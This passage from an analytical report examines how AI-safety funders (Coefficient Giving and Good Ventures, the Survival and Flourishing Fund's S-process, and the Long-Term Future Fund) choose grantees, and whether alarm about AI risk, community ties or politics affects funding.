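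That last remark matters for reading the grant lists, because it means that a refusal by Good Ventures needn't imply a low opinion of the work. It also amounts to an explicit recommendation of sorting by ideology, rather than by views of the risk. Moskovitz did not object to anyone's estimate of the danger from AI, and he said that AI safety deserved more of his attention and already kept him more than fully occupied.

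### What changed in October 2025

On 1 October 2025, Coefficient Giving announced that Good Ventures had reopened some of these areas. Good Ventures would again consider recommendations on digital minds and the moral status of AI. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center work on AI policy and some smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term prospects, but only case by case for now.

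The announcement did not name invertebrates and wild animals or rationalist community building among the dropped areas. The last of these was the AI-related area most closely tied to a particular community. Coefficient Giving did not consider the change large, because by then it could take many proposals to other donors. Relations with the rationalists have since improved enough for Moskovitz to offer money for the first round of Lightcone Commons.

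### Habryka's charge and the replies

Later in 2024, Habryka made the broader accusation that Coefficient Giving might no longer fund any organization he had been excited about in the past. He listed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, his own Lightcone, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the first to warn that AI could kill everyone. He was less sure about Redwood Research. He also included most of the policy work he admired, and claimed that the funder would support nothing "even slightly right of center". He argued that it now funded only people who would never embarrass it, say anything strange or become political opponents.

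Habryka called all this speculative, though he was confident of the broad trends. He also had a stake in the matter, because his organization, Lightcone, had lost its funding. Good Ventures' exit can't explain all of that loss, because part of it came a year earlier. By his account, Coefficient Giving's staff told him in about 2023, after six months of delays, that they would fund LessWrong but none of Lightcone's other projects.

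Muehlhauser's November 2024 clarification was partly a response to charges like these. He wrote that his organization turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it sees, for many different reasons, and that most of the guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong. Often the staff think a project is good but better suited to another funder. He described work that engages conservatives as especially urgent and neglected, and said his team regularly recommended it to several funders.

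He did not say whether Good Ventures was one of them. When a reader pointed this out, lukeprog confirmed that Good Ventures had told the staff it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and far narrower than Habryka had claimed. Good Ventures kept funding groups that worked with both parties, such as the Horizon fellowship, which places people in Democratic and Republican offices.

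Zachary Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, a major organization in that movement, answered the claim about the political right with "This is false," but gave no examples. Others suggested poor tests of the claim, such as a Norwegian think tank and a 2021 grant to an arm of the American Conservative Union for work on criminal justice, made years before the exit. A better example is Sam Hammond, an economist at a right-leaning American think tank, whose advocacy on AI policy Coefficient Giving has funded, although that grant may also have come before the exit. Muehlhauser's admission shows that the claim and Robinson's denial were both overstated. There was a limit on right-leaning work, but it did not cover everything to the right of center.

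Muehlhauser also argued that the limit made little practical difference, because other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, perhaps tens of millions, and his team had found only a few projects good enough to recommend after years of searching. Habryka replied that funders had partly caused the shortage. People who believe the largest donor will not support a right-leaning group are less likely to start one, so we would expect a lack of good proposals whether or not the limit mattered.

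The effect of Good Ventures' limits also depends on its share of the money. Habryka estimated that it supplied about 95 percent of the funding Coefficient Giving influenced in 2024, but Muehlhauser denied that the share was so high, particularly for his own team. Based on the 2025 totals, the share was closer to 80 percent. Good Ventures' preferences still decide most cases, but a group it won't support has more places to seek funding than in 2024.

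Another participant gave a more innocent explanation for the missing names, which was that Coefficient Giving had only two people making technical safety grants and the field was so small that there were few exciting projects to fund. The evidence supports the staffing reason better than the shortage of projects. In early 2025 the technical team concluded that the field was now held back by a lack of money and talent rather than a lack of useful research directions, and its giving more than tripled that year. The field may have improved in the meantime, since better AI models had made experiments easier. But growth that fast suggests that at least some worthwhile projects already existed and no one had considered them.

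Later events allow a rough check of Habryka's predictions.

| Who could not get money, according to Habryka in 2024 | What is known since |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research (he was unsure) | More than $70 million over two years, announced in 2026 |
| Anyone who had created or shaped the field (he later allowed a few exceptions) | $160 million for Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, whom one of Habryka's critics had listed among the field's veterans |
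| Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk | On Coefficient Giving's own staff until 2025 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | No test possible: it closed in April 2024, after grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018 |
| MIRI and Lightcone | Neither is among the few grantees named in Coefficient Giving's 2026 announcement of its expansion |
| Groups studying AI sentience | Eligible again since October 2025 |
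| Policy groups even slightly right of center | A partial limit, confirmed in 2024 and loosened in 2025 |

He was most clearly wrong about technical researchers. But the grants that contradict him came two years later, when Coefficient Giving had far more money and had reopened some areas, so they don't prove that Redwood would have succeeded in 2024. His claims about political and community ties have held up better, and Good Ventures or its adviser has confirmed part of each.

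### Was alarm itself penalized?

The exit is hard to explain as a penalty for being alarmed about AI risk. It also ended funding for people working on farmed shrimp, which has nothing to do with AI risk, and for people asking whether AI systems can suffer, who may think catastrophe likely or unlikely. These groups and the rationalists had in common that Moskovitz felt unable or unwilling to answer for them.

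The staff also don't seem to regard a high estimate of the risk as disqualifying. Muehlhauser, who used to run MIRI, has written that since 2010 his own reasoning has led him to think that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, everyone will probably die or lose nearly all power, though he is less certain once he takes other people's opinions into account. A funder that shunned people for this view would be unlikely to have put him in charge of its AI policy grants. Redwood's head, Buck Shlegeris, also once worked at MIRI, and in 2024 Habryka gave even odds that Shlegeris was on the blacklist. Redwood has now received one of the largest grants in the field, so a history in the community is evidently not enough to exclude a technical laboratory.

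The most direct accusation came from a critic who was more comfortable than Habryka with political caution. The critic reported seeing Coefficient Giving try to block or restrain several efforts to explain the danger plainly to policymakers, and thought it had failed to support people who spoke openly about losing control of AI. As the critic understood it, the funder thought the messengers were too inexperienced and might do harm. That might have been a sound judgment of quality or an unstated way of screening out alarmed people, but the critic named no cases, so nobody else can tell which. The critic also said the blocking had become less severe, perhaps because Coefficient Giving had come to view direct advocacy more favorably.

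Some pessimists complain more generally that the funder's own forecasts put powerful AI too far in the future and made disaster look too unlikely, and that these forecasts decided who got money. They point to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a member of staff, whose central estimate for transformative AI was around 2050. Berger has now conceded the point about timing, at least for himself. If the forecasts did guide the money, groups planning for an early arrival would have struggled to get funding before about 2025 and found it easier since. But slow research looks like a better investment to anyone who expects to have decades, so the earlier pattern could have arisen without any dislike of alarmed people.

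A funder may also reject a group for its community ties rather than its alarm about AI, and the two reasons are easy to confuse. MIRI is very pessimistic, belongs to the rationalist community and campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so a refusal to fund it could be due to any of these. Lightcone is easier to interpret because Moskovitz said explicitly that he no longer wanted to answer for its community. Since many of the most alarmed people in the field belong to that community, his decision reduced their chances of funding more than other people's, even though their beliefs were not his reason.

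There is less evidence on pause advocacy. According to Luke Muehlhauser, most of the AI money has gone to training people and producing basic knowledge, because the staff are so uncertain about how large the risk is and what would reduce it. This puts campaigns for any specific policy at a disadvantage, including campaigns for a halt. Muehlhauser has also said that AI companies need substantial regulation, and that organizations his team has directed money to regularly propose rules that nearly all of the leading companies oppose. That counts against a rumor that Coefficient Giving avoided advocacy to stay on good terms with the companies, though rules that companies oppose can be much less restrictive than a halt.

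Some employees have spoken warmly of people who make more radical demands. In a later comment, Muehlhauser wrote that those who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should argue this "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest obstacle to action was a lack of political will. He also thought that most concrete progress came from years of work behind the scenes. Another employee praised the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 pause letter. This person thought the letter had started a public debate that helped a more conventional group, The Future Society, in its conversations with European policymakers. This resembles the positive flank effect that Haines saw in the civil rights movement, and a funder that believed in it might pay for both kinds of group. But the organizations that Coefficient Giving named when it announced its expansion in 2026 do research, training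 and career advice, and none campaigns for a halt.

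## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: selection by panels that disagree

Much of Jaan Tallinn's published list of priorities consists of restrictions on AI, including speed limits, certification of data centers and a global off-switch. The list doesn't forecast how AI will develop, but the request for an off-switch suggests that he doesn't expect AI to stay easy to control. Tallinn, who was also an early investor in Anthropic, offers the list to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders as guidance. The fund tells applicants that recommenders are free to support work outside the funders' priorities and will sometimes do so.

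SFF started in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from Tallinn's earlier donations to another non-profit. It calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organizes applications and evaluations while the donors make the gifts. It is the main public route to Tallinn's money. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn 2025) reports that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024.

### From application to grant

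SFF chooses grants through the S-process, short for "simulation process". An application first needs a speculation grant, a fast grant that one trusted person, called a speculator, can approve alone. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the speculators, and between 30 and 40 of them stay on from year to year. More than 95 percent of the applications that past panels evaluated had a speculation grant. A recommender can add an application that lacks one, but rarely does.

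An applicant therefore needs to convince only one speculator to reach the panel. If 35 speculators each had a 5 percent chance of liking a proposal and decided independently, the chance that at least one would like it would be 83 percent. In practice, they don't all read every proposal. They also have some incentive to back applicants they think the panel will favor, because SFF replenishes their budgets when a later round settles their grants, but they don't yet know who will be on the panel.

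The recommenders then skim every eligible application, study some more closely, and discuss them in writing and at meetings. For each applicant they assess, they draw a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good they think each additional dollar would do. The curve normally slopes down, because a group's first $100,000 may pay for its best researcher, while its tenth $100,000 may pay for a nicer office. Recommenders can change their curves as they learn from one another.

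Tallinn also draws a curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct another dollar. The software combines his curves with the recommenders' curves to produce a list of grants, which Tallinn can adjust. He can also fund a group that the process did not endorse. SFF subtracts a grantee's speculation grant from its final award. If the speculation grant was larger, the grantee keeps it and gets nothing more.

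### A worked example

Suppose a funder has $1 million and a panel of two, Ana and Ben. Ana favors a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and Ben favors a laboratory that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They score the first dollar to each group as follows.

| | Halt campaign | Evaluation lab |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 |

Each score above zero falls by one point for every $100,000 the group receives, whoever it comes from.

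The funder scores Ana and Ben in the same way. The first dollar entrusted to Ana is worth 8 points and the first entrusted to Ben is worth 10, and both scores fall by one point per $100,000. The best division is the one at which the next dollar would be worth the same with either of them. If *a* and *b* are their budgets in units of $100,000, then

8 − *a* = 10 − *b*, and *a* + *b* = 10

so Ana gets $400,000 and Ben gets $600,000. The software spends each budget a little at a time on whatever its owner values most. Even after $400,000, Ana thinks the campaign's next dollar is worth 6 points, more than she would give the lab's first, so all her money goes to the campaign. All of Ben's goes to the lab.

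Now suppose Ana argues so well in the meetings that the funder raises her starting score to 12 and lowers Ben's to 6. Her budget doubles to $800,000, and his falls to $200,000. The campaign gets twice as much as before, although neither recommender has changed their mind about it.

Under the S-process, one enthusiast can get a group funded even on a larger panel. Suppose there are six recommenders with $500,000 each, and the four new ones agree with Ben that the campaign is worthless. In a vote, the campaign would lose five to one and get nothing. If the panel averaged its scores, the campaign's first dollar would score only 1.7 points, behind any group to which the other five each gave more than 2. The S-process would give the campaign Ana's whole $500,000, unless she prefers another applicant.

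SFF intends this. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the system generally favors grants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everybody finds acceptable. Ana's colleagues can't veto her choice, but they can try to talk her or the funder out of it. If they fail, they can publicly disendorse the grant, which puts an asterisk beside it on SFF's list.

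The funder's opinion still matters a great deal, because it determines how much Ana can spend. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, an essay comparing the method with ordinary foundations, points out that recommenders compete for the funder's approval, which gives them a reason to recommend what the funder already likes. Habryka, who has since built his own version of the S-process, replied that the competition also produces criticism. He argued that foundation employees share a reputation and tend not to disagree in front of the donor, whereas recommenders with different worldviews criticize one another's evaluations. Both points seem right. A very alarmed recommender can get money for a group that nobody else on the panel wants to fund, but only as much as Tallinn is willing to let that person direct.

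### The 2025 round

Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, divided among three tracks. Six sat on the Main track, including Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks. Three sat on the Fairness track, which looks for ways to keep AI from benefiting only a privileged few. The other three, among them the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, sat on the Freedom track, which is concerned with AI concentrating authority in governments or companies. Recommenders on every track could support any eligible application, and they often supported applications outside their own track.

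SFF had expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million, and Tallinn had pledged at least $10 million, but the recommendations came to $34.33 million. About 86 percent of this went to work on AI, or between 82 and 89 percent depending on how one counts groups that also do other things. Biosecurity was second, with about $2.6 million.

The AI money can be divided by each grantee's main activity, though only roughly, since many groups do several kinds of work.

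| Type of work | Approximate total | Larger grants |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, law and governance | $12M | AI Policy Institute, $1.64M; a RAND Corporation policy center, $1.02M |
| Forecasts, journalism and public warnings | $7M | AI Futures Project, $2.04M; MIRI, $1.61M; Palisade Research, $1.13M |
| Technical research and evaluation | $6M | FAR AI, $919,000; METR, $548,000 |
| Training and community infrastructure | $3.5M | Lightcone Infrastructure, $1.31M; PIBBSS, $1.01M |

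Technical research got about a fifth of SFF's AI money. Coefficient Giving gave it more than twice that share that year, so a policy or campaigning group might reasonably see SFF as the more promising funder, however alarmed the group is about AI.

The announcement also breaks each grant down by track. All the tracks judged the same applications, so differences between them must come largely from the recommenders and their budgets. The table gives the breakdown for eight grantees, in thousands of dollars. Its last column is for the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an imaginary panelist that SFF created by averaging everyone's curves with equal weight.

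| Grantee | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1,530 | 361 | 0 | 144 |
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 |
| Palisade Research | 477 | 441 | 0 | 216 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1,245 | 26 | 0 | 40 |
| METR | 192 | 265 | 15 | 76 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 |
| A responsible-AI lab at Cornell | 0 | 0 | 170 | 0 |

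The first three are among the most alarmed groups in the field. The AI Futures Project is best known for a scenario in which AI takes over within a few years, MIRI wants an international halt, and Palisade demonstrates dangerous behavior by AI systems to the public and policymakers. The Fairness recommenders gave them nothing, preferring governance researchers, a standards group and academics who work on the social effects of AI. Even within a single fund, recommenders with different views of the risk seem to choose different grantees.

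This evidence isn't conclusive, because the Fairness track directed only $1.8 million. With so little to spend, its members may have thought well of Palisade and still preferred other groups, or they may have noticed that Palisade was already getting plenty. They also differ from the other recommenders in their professional interests, not just in how worried they are. An academic who studies discrimination by algorithms might turn down a forecasting group because its work is unfamiliar, without a firm view on the chance of extinction.

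The averaged recommender's choices suggest what SFF would fund if it relied more on consensus. Its three largest grants went to FAR AI (which does technical safety research), the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. It gave MIRI nothing, which is consistent with MIRI having owed its money to one or two strong supporters, though this may be partly because other recommenders had already met much of MIRI's need.

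Tallinn's influence is visible in the totals. Before the round, SFF expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each. The Freedom track directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the Main track's $14.97 million, although it had half as many members. This was about $4.7 million per recommender, compared with $2.5 million on the Main track and $600,000 on the Fairness track. The funder's curves, rather than a vote of the panel, therefore put the groups that the Fairness recommenders liked at a disadvantage.

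More than a quarter of the money, $9.7 million, was in matching pledges, which pay out only if the grantee raises money elsewhere. Tallinn introduced them as an experiment to get applicants to fundraise more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". Applicants could choose whether to take part and at what rate, and the software favored those who did. MIRI had to raise $1.39 million by the end of 2025 to collect the same amount from Tallinn. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a less generous rate and had to raise almost $2.8 million to collect $696,000. Matching pledges partly offset the advantage of having a single enthusiast, since a group that appeals to nobody else can't collect the money. SFF also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund 2025), a list of grants its recommenders would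 have made with more money, in the hope that other donors would fund them.

### When recommenders run grantees

Soares and Bourgon sat on the panel in the year MIRI got $1.6 million, an obvious conflict of interest. Only $46,000 of that came from their own track, Main, and the rest came from the Freedom track, where neither sat. Both may have abstained on MIRI's application, which would explain the split, or the other four Main recommenders may have been less keen on MIRI. The announcement does not explain how the panel handled the conflict.

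The split by track can't rule out subtler favors. A recommender who stays out of the decision on their own group can still talk to colleagues about it, or be generous to a colleague's group and hope for the same in return. The Main track gave $251,000 to the Eisenstat Research Program, which received half of its funding through MIRI, and the list doesn't show which recommenders supported the grant. Three of the twelve recommenders were anonymous, so outsiders could not check their affiliations.

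Andrew Critch, who established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped invent the S-process, has a similar tie. He is the volunteer president of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which received $549,000 in 2026. A fund could avoid such conflicts by choosing only outsiders as recommenders, but they would know less about the applicants.

### The 2026 round

SFF planned a bigger and broader program for 2026. The main round kept its three tracks and had an estimated budget of $14 million to $28 million. SFF added three themed rounds of $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare, and "human self-enhancement and empowerment", each with its own recommenders. It hoped to reach organizations that earlier rounds had overlooked. In explaining the enhancement round, SFF warned that AI could replace the human species entirely if people were not careful, and suggested that more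 intelligent humans might keep pace with it. In explaining the climate round, it described AI's present effect on the environment as tiny.

About 200 applications reached the main panel, up from about 120 the year before. The round produced 115 grants worth $63.64 million, with Moskovitz as a second funder. In both years, well over half of the applications that reached the panel received a grant. The amounts varied widely, from $4,000 for a project called Viva City Galactic to $3.7 million for Lightcone. If alarm affects SFF's decisions, it probably does so mostly in the size of the grant, or earlier, when speculators decide which applications reach the panel.

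The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt, and $38,000 for its German counterpart. The first grant was the tenth largest of the round. METR, which measures what AI systems can do and is the closest real equivalent to Ben's laboratory, got $2.2 million, including a $1.4 million matching pledge. Lightcone got the largest grant, and most of it came from Moskovitz, whose foundation had stopped supporting Lightcone two years earlier.

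Some grants fund technology that would be needed for restrictions on Tallinn's list, such as a speed limit or an off-switch. TamperSec got $598,000 for hardware security, which could help inspectors verify what an AI data center is doing. Ulyssean got $338,000 for verification and security tools. More modest rules would also need this kind of technology, and an engineer could work on it without being especially worried about extinction.

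Many other grants have little to do with how dangerous AI is:

- $1.36 million for the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which works on extending human life
- $297,000 for a healthcare AI project at the University of California, Berkeley
- $295,000 for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group
- $250,000 for research and advocacy on self-governing jurisdictions
- $111,000 for the Earth Species Project, which studies animal communication
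- $46,000 for an insider history of Leverage Research, a controversial organization

### Does SFF reward alarm or variety?

The 2025 round is reasonable evidence that SFF favors groups that are alarmed about AI risk. The AI Futures Project, MIRI and Palisade together received 14 percent of the money, and their average grant was about four times the average for the round. But they are also among the best-known groups in the field, and well-known groups tend to have larger budgets, which could explain the larger grants. SFF also gave $1.5 million to SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $1.02 million to RAND's policy center, which isn't known for pessimism.

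The case is weaker in 2026. The AI Futures Project and Palisade together received $3.1 million. MIRI, which may not have applied, does not appear among the grantees, although it received money on behalf of two smaller projects. The three organizations' share of the round fell from 14 percent to 5 percent, or to about 7 percent if PauseAI Global is included. If Tallinn's worries about AI were driving the selection, we would expect the most alarmed groups to do at least as well in a round almost twice as large.

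The better explanation is that SFF rewards having a devoted supporter. The S-process protects applicants who divide opinion, which helps alarmed groups but also helps others. Recommenders publicly disendorsed only two grants in 2025: $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, and $30,000 for a firm called Zig Zag Technology. Nobody publicly objected to the money for MIRI. At least two recommenders objected to the Ovelle grant, but it still went ahead.

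The recommenders who support a group also change from year to year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names three Main recommenders: the blogger Scott Alexander; Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours; and Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus. None of them was among the named recommenders a year later, when two people from MIRI were on the Main track. Typically, three to six of a panel's six to twelve members have served before. An alarmed group could do well one year and badly the next because its champion has left, even if neither the group nor Tallinn has changed.

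Community ties are the main rival explanation. After his first round as a recommender, in 2021, Mowshowitz concluded that the effective altruism movement had largely captured the money, and that reputations and relationships within the movement had strongly influenced the decisions. Most of the money that year went to organizations that advertised their connection to it. Recent lists are more varied, and the Fairness track in particular brought in people from outside. But Tallinn and SFF's organizers still choose the candidates for each panel, and people who already know those candidates can find devoted supporters more easily.

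### Complaints about the 2026 process

A recommender on the 2026 Main track published a long complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal*, before the funders made their decisions. The recommender liked the basic idea of the S-process and thought SFF did more good than harm, but guessed that its grants achieved only somewhat more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

Lack of time was a large part of the problem. SFF told recommenders that the work would take 30 hours, but the required tasks alone took much longer. One task was to look at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and rate it from 0 to 4, all within an hour, which allows about 20 seconds per application. The recommender doubted they had read any application in full, and recommenders often relied on AI-written summaries. Applicants had to fill out an exceptionally long form and then wait five months after the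 deadline for a decision.

Some recommenders also drew curves that did not express their views. One experienced panelist's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the panelist changed some of them after the critic objected. A recommender who thought they might be this panelist said that the numbers had made more sense in context but agreed with the complaint overall. These mistakes matter because the S-process software allocates money according to the curves as drawn, so a recommender who draws a curve too steeply will underfund a group they want to help.

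Ethan Ashkie, who heads Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, disputed several details. He said recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and did divide the work among themselves. He also said the bug that made the skimming task impossible to complete affected three applications, and that the company fixed it within a day of hearing about it. Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, he added, so some applicants did not have to wait for the full round. He conceded that the software did not always meet a high standard, but worried that a shorter form would attract more low-effort applications.

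Mowshowitz, who was also on the 2026 panel, his fourth, thought the specific criticisms were valid. He had always spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times that, and he still felt short of time in 2026 even though he had evaluated many of the applicants before. He wrote that nobody could keep 200 applications in their head and that the process was clearly breaking down. He still viewed SFF positively overall. He thought the tools had improved and the applicants were much better than in the past, and he would have been glad to see his choices receive far more money than the round had available.

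The overload probably favors applicants the recommenders already know. A recommender with 20 seconds for an application will recognize MIRI or METR, but may never learn what is good about a new group in Nairobi or Seoul. This works against newcomers who are alarmed about AI risk as much as those with moderate views.

SFF also has trouble creating new groups, which Coefficient Giving is trying to do through Project Tailwind. A recommender who serves for a few months and then returns to another job can't promise anyone funding for next year. Speculators can do some of this work, but with smaller sums.

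The critic's complaint most relevant to alarmed groups was that SFF had recently tried confusing eligibility rules, partly meant to keep "advocacy" from taking up a large fraction of its grants. Such a limit would penalize groups for the remedy they pursue rather than for their view of the risk, and it would most affect those whose alarm has led them to campaign. PauseAI Global still received its $1.5 million.

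## The Long-Term Future Fund and regranting: second chances for applicants others refuse

A $30,000 grant for six months of research is too small for most large funders, and SFF's panels take months to decide. Until August 2026, people seeking such grants could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure, according to EA Funds.

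The LTFF began as something like a second chance. Its first manager, Nick Beckstead, was supposed to use it for grants he wanted to make but couldn't through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He explained in *EA Funds*, an update from the Centre for Effective Altruism, that he had come across fewer of these than expected, and he stepped down.

### How the fund decided

Nearly all the managers worked part time, typically three to ten hours a week, alongside jobs such as safety research or running an organization. One manager would study an application and score it from −5 to +5. Others could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. Most grants were between $5,000 and $200,000.

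The average score an application needed for funding from the Long-Term Future Fund depended on how much money the fund had. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 in August 2023, according to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023).

The fund illustrated these bars with invented grants modeled on real applications. Even with only $100,000 to spend in six months, it might pay $55,000 for a highly recommended computer scientist to look for new ways advanced models fail. With $10 million, it might also spend $2,000 to send a doctoral student to a conference, although the managers didn't think the student's research would have much impact.

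Averaging scores disadvantages applicants who divide opinion. At a bar of 2.9, three scores of 3 are enough for a grant, but scores of 5, 5 and −2 are not, because they average 2.7. Under SFF's S-process, either of the evaluators who gave a 5 could have funded the project.

In practice, the LTFF often had few managers' views to average. Applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and by then only one manager usually evaluated each application, with the chair as a second check. Asya Bergal, the departing chair, suggested in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". For an applicant alarmed about AI risk, the chances of funding probably depended heavily on which manager got the application.

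### What the managers believed

The LTFF's managers held different views of the risk. In ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, a group of grantmakers that largely overlaps with the LTFF's reports a broad range of views on the dangers of AI, when they might arise and how to reduce them. In 2023, someone from the LTFF wrote in a discussion of EA Funds' organizational update that many of its grants probably made sense only if there was a non-trivial chance of a large AI or biological catastrophe within 20 to 100 years. People who put that chance anywhere from 5 to 90 percent could accept this reasoning.

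The fund's managers said they wanted a clear account of how a project would reduce the risk, but would fund an unproven applicant or an idea that would probably fail. They were the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of explaining technical ideas to the public outside academic papers and dense blog posts. They tried to avoid funding work that could speed up AI considerably or make a dangerous system look safe.

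A manager's alarm about AI could affect how they applied these criteria. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years will worry more about research that brings it six months closer. But the criteria don't require an applicant to be alarmed.

Community ties may have mattered more. A former manager wrote in a comment on Bergal's post that they had become skeptical of an arrangement that moved money mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision. They thought that full-time staff and recruiting from a wider pool would help.

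### The separation from Open Philanthropy

By 2023, the LTFF was closely tied to Open Philanthropy, the funder it was supposed to complement. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40 percent of the fund's money and paid all of EA Funds' operating costs. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the LTFF, and her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent organization.

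That year EA Funds and Open Philanthropy agreed to separate. Bergal would step down as chair, and the head of EA Funds, Caleb Parikh, would report to a different board member. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a temporary match, paying $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. It excluded the largest donors from the match so that the LTFF would not replace one dominant donor with another. EA Funds hoped the separation would bring more varied views into grantmaking and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

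By 21 December 2023, donors had given the $1.75 million needed to unlock the full match. Open Philanthropy later stopped paying for the LTFF's grants but kept paying for its staff. Open Philanthropy's *EA Funds operating expenses 2025* records $602,000, mostly for the salaries of operations and logistics staff.

In 2025, EA Funds merged into CEA, whose operations Open Philanthropy also supported. CEA promised to keep the funds' grant money separate from its own budget. It acknowledged that the merger was in some tension with its aim of diversifying funding, because projects competing with CEA might find it harder to get money.

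The separation made the LTFF's choices more independent, but the fund also shrank. It gave about $10 million in 2022 and, by Manifund's figures, $1.2 million in 2025. The loss of Open Philanthropy's money probably explains part of the fall, and slow decisions and weak fundraising may have contributed. When Good Ventures withdrew from several areas in 2024, the LTFF hoped to meet some of the need but was poorly placed to do so.

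Most of the LTFF's grantees had probably not been refused elsewhere first. In Zhang (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated that only about 10 percent of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. Open Philanthropy had no open application for technical safety research at the time, and only one person working full time on those grants. The grantmaker therefore warned against assuming that a project was poor because Open Philanthropy had not funded it. An LTFF manager in the same discussion disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's decisions, but also thought it couldn't handle so many small grants.

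### Delays and closure

The LTFF's growth made it unreliable. From January 2022 to April 2023, half of its applicants waited more than 29 days for an answer, and Bergal put the average wait over the fund's whole history at 54 days. The fund also reported less about its grants after Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports because the managers were overwhelmed. The last report covers grants up to March 2024.

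In April 2026, the new director of EA Funds wrote that some applicants had waited too long, and announced a search for full-time leadership. Four months later, the managers decided to close the Long-Term Future Fund instead. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives Parikh's reasons, including that the managers had better uses for their time and that other funders had arrived.

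Parikh also disagreed with the case for full-time staff. Parikh argued that people who only make grants spend too little time on research or building organizations to develop deep views, so they struggle to back promising ideas that have low status. Bergal had found that part-time managers missed deadlines and could not be counted on to work regular hours. Either problem could hurt an applicant with an unusual view of the risk, who needs an evaluator with enough expertise to recognize a good idea and enough time to look at it.

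Parikh's account also shows how a fund can become less likely to support some approaches to AI risk without disliking them. Some of the grants Parikh most wanted to make, such as those to individuals, companies or work close to policy advocacy, were legally complicated for CEA, and others put its reputation at risk. Over time, Parikh began to consider only what CEA could easily handle. Although the fund was independent of Open Philanthropy's money, CEA, as its host, still limited the grants it made.

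About a quarter of the LTFF's remaining $3.7 million went to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and the managers kept control of the rest. The new fund's full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis. The fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and has promised quarterly reports and faster answers.

### The AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Manifund

In December 2023, LTFF managers launched the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) for donors who wanted to support only work on AI. It scores applications the same way as the LTFF, with a funding bar of 2.5 to 3. Parikh and Habryka belonged to both teams, so an applicant refused by one fund could easily have the same reviewers at the other. The ARM Fund's other early members included Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI researcher who ran an organization that campaigned for AI regulation.

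The ARM Fund advertises its independence from AI companies. Its *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that companies may play down risks to protect their products and that outside researchers may feel freer to criticize them. But the fund's advisory board included people from another funder, Open Philanthropy, according to the ARM Fund's *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023). The ARM Fund also promised to announce its grants but listed only grants that its team had recommended at the LTFF, so it is hard to tell whether the two funds' choices differ.

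On Manifund, by contrast, a regrantor can approve a project without a committee or an average score, sometimes within days, and the proposal and decision are public. This suits applicants who need only one person to share their view, but it works less well for people with sensitive information, who can't make their case in private. Posting a proposal also doesn't guarantee that anyone with money will read it.

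### When another funder's refusal matters

A funder that considers proposals others have rejected faces adverse selection. The proposals it receives are worse than average because better-informed funders have already funded the good ones.

Suppose 100 people apply for grants and half of the proposals are good. A well-informed funder accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad. It refuses 50 proposals, of which only 5 are good. All 50 then go to a second funder, which accepts 70 percent of good proposals and 30 percent of bad ones. The second funder makes about 17 grants, and 21 percent of them go to good projects. If it had seen all 100 proposals, 70 percent of its grants would have gone to good projects.

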